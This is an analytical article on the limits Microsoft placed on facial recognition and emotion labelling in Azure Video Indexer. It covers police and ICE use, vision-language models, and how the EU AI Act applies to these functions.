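On September 14, 2023, Microsoft retired the Video Analyzer preset in Azure Media Services, a ready-made setting that extracted information from video and audio. Microsoft's *Media Services Video Analyzer retirement and migration* cites the Responsible AI Standard as the reason, but directs customers to Video Indexer, which it describes as having more advanced features. The move makes sense if Microsoft wanted to bring video analysis under a service that already required approval to identify faces, though it didn't reduce what approved customers could do.

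## What did the limits leave open, and have they held?

Microsoft's 2022 decision covered certain functions of certain products. Video Indexer kept a tool for labelling emotions. The ban on American police use dated from 2020. Microsoft has since added AI models that can describe a picture in ordinary language.

### Emotion from words

Video Indexer still labels emotions, but it does so from the transcript, and customers need no approval to use this feature. According to Microsoft, the service transcribes the speech and passes each sentence to a model, which gives a confidence score for each emotion, such as joy, sadness, anger or fear. A sentence gets an emotion label only if a score passes a threshold and the model detects no ambiguity between positive and negative emotions. All other sentences get the label "neutral".

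If a flood victim tells a reporter, "I'm furious that nobody warned us," the model will probably label this as anger. If she adds, "I was terrified, but so happy to see the boat," the model may well label the mixture of fear and joy "neutral", as it would a sentence about the time of day. An editor searching for emotional moments would then miss this one.

Microsoft warns that the model may perform poorly on sarcasm and does not account for context. The model works in English, so the service translates other languages first. A mistake in the transcript or translation can therefore lead the model to identify the wrong emotion.

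Microsoft tells customers never to use the model to evaluate employees, monitor individuals or judge anyone's emotional state or ability. The warning makes sense because a sentence can express an emotion that the speaker doesn't feel, as when a newsreader quotes a grieving parent. This hardly matters for an archive search, since the editor is looking for the words.

An employer could ignore the warning fairly easily. Video Indexer assigns each transcript line to a speaker, and staff can type in the speaker's name, so a manager could index a recorded meeting and see who said the angry sentences. Speaker labels don't carry over between files, so monitoring people across hundreds of meetings would be laborious. Still, Microsoft relies on a written warning for emotion in text, though it withdrew its tool for detecting emotion in faces.

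Andrew McStay criticised the withdrawal's narrow scope in the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, noting that Microsoft was retiring emotion inference only in Azure Face. For everything else, Microsoft had spoken of a need to "carefully analyse all AI systems that purport to infer people's emotional states", which he considered much weaker than a promise to stop. He suspected that Azure Face was easy to give up because it didn't work and was hurting the company's reputation.

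McStay also cited a 2020 Microsoft patent for a system that would score meetings using facial expressions, physiological states and room temperature. Another Microsoft project, AffectiveSpotlight, picked out expressive members of an online audience for the speaker to see. McStay wanted the company to stop processing all data about emotion, except possibly when copying a person's expressions onto an avatar without labelling or recording them.

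He was right about the scope, as Video Indexer's transcript labels show. A patent is weaker evidence, since companies patent many things they never sell. The scientific case against reading emotions from faces doesn't fully apply to text, because people often say outright that they are angry. Customers need to know how often the labels are wrong, but Microsoft's note gives no error rate for them.

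### The ban on police use

On June 11, 2020, Microsoft announced that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had strong regulation grounded in human rights, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Video Indexer overview*. The rules for Video Indexer bar customers from using any Azure facial recognition service, or letting others use it, "by or for a police department in the United States". The word "for" means that contractors also can't run searches on a department's behalf.

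Microsoft has said it refused a California police department's request for real-time face recognition on body cameras and dashboard cameras during patrols. It called this use "premature", according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. A patrol officer may pass hundreds of strangers in a shift, and each face would require a new search with its own chance of a false match.

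In May 2024 Microsoft added the police ban to the terms of Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models, including some that accept images. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that the new terms also bar police worldwide from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled surroundings.

The change was less strict than that headline suggests. An earlier version of the terms had forbidden all customers from using Azure OpenAI to identify or verify people by their faces. The new version made the ban on American police explicit but, as Biometric Update observed, may have given police in other countries more options.

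The ban covers only facial recognition. It doesn't stop an American police department from using Video Indexer to transcribe interviews, read text in footage or search for objects, which since March 2024 have included handguns and rifles. Microsoft evidently expects some such customers, because in its note on the service it advises anyone using these functions for law enforcement to have a person check the results.

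### The ICE reports

In February 2026, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published reports based on leaked files about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out immigration arrests and deportations. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples* (2026), +972 reported that ICE was using Video Indexer and Azure Vision, Microsoft's image-analysis service. The data ICE held on Microsoft's servers grew from 400 terabytes in July 2025 to almost 1,400 in January 2026.

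Microsoft replied that it provided "cloud-based productivity and collaboration tools" to ICE through partners, as Singh (2026) reported for Reuters. It said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that it did not believe ICE was engaged in it. ICE declined to comment on specific tools used in ongoing criminal investigations. In January, Microsoft had said it had no AI contracts "tied specifically to enforcement activities". That statement could still be true if Microsoft had a general contract under which ICE staff could use the same tools for enforcement.

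Neither Windows Central nor Reuters reports whether ICE had face identification switched on, or what material it analysed. +972 mentioned that the tools can detect faces and emotions, but it was describing what Microsoft offers customers in general. ICE could have used Video Indexer only to transcribe recordings. The growth in storage doesn't show how ICE used the tool, because the files don't list the kinds of data and the agency's workforce was expanding rapidly at the time.

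If ICE used face identification, it needed Microsoft's approval for one of the listed purposes. These include helping to prosecute a suspect who is already under arrest, but not finding people to arrest. Microsoft could clear up much of the uncertainty by saying whether it had approved ICE for any of these purposes, but it told The Guardian that it doesn't comment on how specific customers use its technology.

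The 2020 ban probably doesn't cover ICE. "Police department" normally means a city or town force, and ICE belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, although its officers make arrests and so do police work in the everyday sense. Microsoft also uses "law enforcement" elsewhere in its Video Indexer rules when it means a wider group. The ban would apply if ICE ran a face search for a local police department. It is less clear whether the ban covers county sheriffs and state troopers, who do much the same work as a city force under another name.

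In the replies that Reuters and Windows Central quote, Microsoft relied on its rule against mass surveillance, not on the police ban. That rule protects individuals less, because an agency that searches footage for one named person isn't obviously conducting mass surveillance, even if the software scans thousands of bystanders to find that person.

Microsoft has enforced the surveillance rule against at least one government customer. In September 2025 it cut an Israeli military unit off from some of its services, but only after journalists reported mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls and, according to Singh, early evidence supported their reports. On ICE, Microsoft called on Congress, the executive branch and the courts to draw "clear legal lines" for police use of new technology.

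### Live video and customers' own machines

The newer versions of Video Indexer do less with faces than the original. The version that runs on a customer's own machines can transcribe speech, find objects and summarise recordings, but Microsoft lists no face functions for it. The live version detects and counts people and vehicles. It gives each person an ID based on appearance and location, not biometric data, according to Microsoft's *Live AI insights catalog for Azure AI Video Indexer*. A person who leaves the frame and returns gets a new ID.

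Customers can still look for particular people without face identification. Since March 2026, the detectors they define in words have also accepted attributes such as colour or clothing. Microsoft gives "person wearing a hard hat" as an example. A security guard could presumably describe someone's coat and get an alert whenever a similar coat appears. This is much less reliable than a face match, but it doesn't require a name, a stored photograph or approval for face identification.

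The on-premises version also accepts AI models from outside Microsoft, so a customer could try to connect another company's face recognition software. Microsoft says customers are responsible for making sure such models meet responsible AI standards. Its approval process for face identification applies only to its own face software.

Microsoft must approve a customer's subscription before the on-premises software can run. After that, the videos and results stay with the customer, and Microsoft receives only billing and monitoring information. This protects the people in the footage from having their images sent to another company, but it also means Microsoft can't use the results to check whether the customer is following the rules.

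### Models that need no face tool

The live version uses vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in ordinary language. Microsoft suggests that a safety officer might ask whether anyone is missing mandatory safety gear, or an analyst might ask what led to a vehicle accident.

Vision-language models are harder to restrict than the Face API. Face identification was a separate operation, so Microsoft could switch it off for customers it had not approved. A vision-language model handles all questions about a picture in the same way. If it can tell whether a floor is wet, it can probably also guess a woman's age, and it may be able to name her if she is famous. It needs no face template or stored collection of faces to name her, because it may have learned to connect her name with her appearance during training. A supplier can train the model to refuse such questions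 or forbid them by contract, but neither is as dependable as removing a function.

Microsoft warns that Video Indexer's summaries of live footage may be wrong about a person's gender or age, and it gives a similar warning for summaries of recorded video. The guesses that Microsoft withdrew from the Face API have therefore partly returned in these summaries.

Independent evaluators reviewed about 100 videos to test the live summaries. Microsoft reports a "high average score" but does not give the score itself or a separate result for personal attributes.

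The contractual rules are stricter than the software's limits. The 2024 terms for Azure OpenAI restricted face recognition and banned emotion recognition and other kinds of facial analysis. But those terms were written for Azure OpenAI, and the live version of Video Indexer runs models on the customer's own machines. For that version, Microsoft refers customers to the "applicable terms of service" and codes of conduct, but does not specify in its note what they may ask about a person's face.

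Microsoft still combines descriptions with names. It has announced that its newer Content Understanding service can add face identification to the information it extracts from a video.

### What European law adds

Microsoft can rewrite its own rules, but the European Union's AI Act is a law that applies to suppliers and to the organisations that use their systems. Some of its most relevant parts have yet to take effect. Under the Act, "high-risk" systems are legal but carry extra duties. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for these systems, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

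The table lists the rules that matter most for a service like Video Indexer. Its sources are that timeline, the list of banned practices in the European Commission's *AI Act*, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotion from faces at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2, 2025 |
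| Inferring emotion from faces elsewhere | High-risk, unless exempt | December 2, 2027 |
| Live face identification by police in public places | Banned, with narrow exceptions | February 2, 2025 |
| Other face identification without the person's active involvement | High-risk, unless exempt | December 2, 2027 |
| Face verification only | Outside the high-risk biometric category | Not applicable |

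An employer in the EU therefore couldn't legally read its staff's moods from their faces with a tool like the one Microsoft retired. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines leave emotions inferred from written text outside the ban, and the 2026 draft adds that typed text isn't biometric data. An employer who used Video Indexer's transcript-based emotion labels to judge staff would break Microsoft's rules but probably not this part of the Act.

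Microsoft's note leaves some doubt about whether the service detects emotion from text alone. In its general description of the service, Microsoft mentions "voice tonality analysis" among the technologies behind insights such as text-based emotion detection. The Commission's draft treats the voice as a possible source of biometric data, so a tool that judged emotion from tone could fall under the ban at work. But Microsoft says in its more detailed description that the emotion model works only on the text, which is probably correct.

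Searching an archive by face is more likely to fall under the Act. The draft treats a system as remote biometric identification if its purpose is to identify people, it does so without their active involvement, and it compares their biometric data with a reference database. When a broadcaster uses Video Indexer to find a minister in old news footage, the search appears to meet all three conditions, so it would count as high-risk even though no police are involved and the footage isn't live.

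A supplier can claim an exemption if it documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database, but not if the system profiles people. The draft also states that data about dead people can't be biometric. This could help an archive of old films, but a search for a dead politician would usually scan the faces of living people too.

The draft is more lenient about clothing. It gives the example of a system that follows a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket, which the European Commission does not consider biometric. For the same reason, the live version's tracking by appearance would probably fall outside the biometric rules, even when a guard uses it to follow one person around a building.
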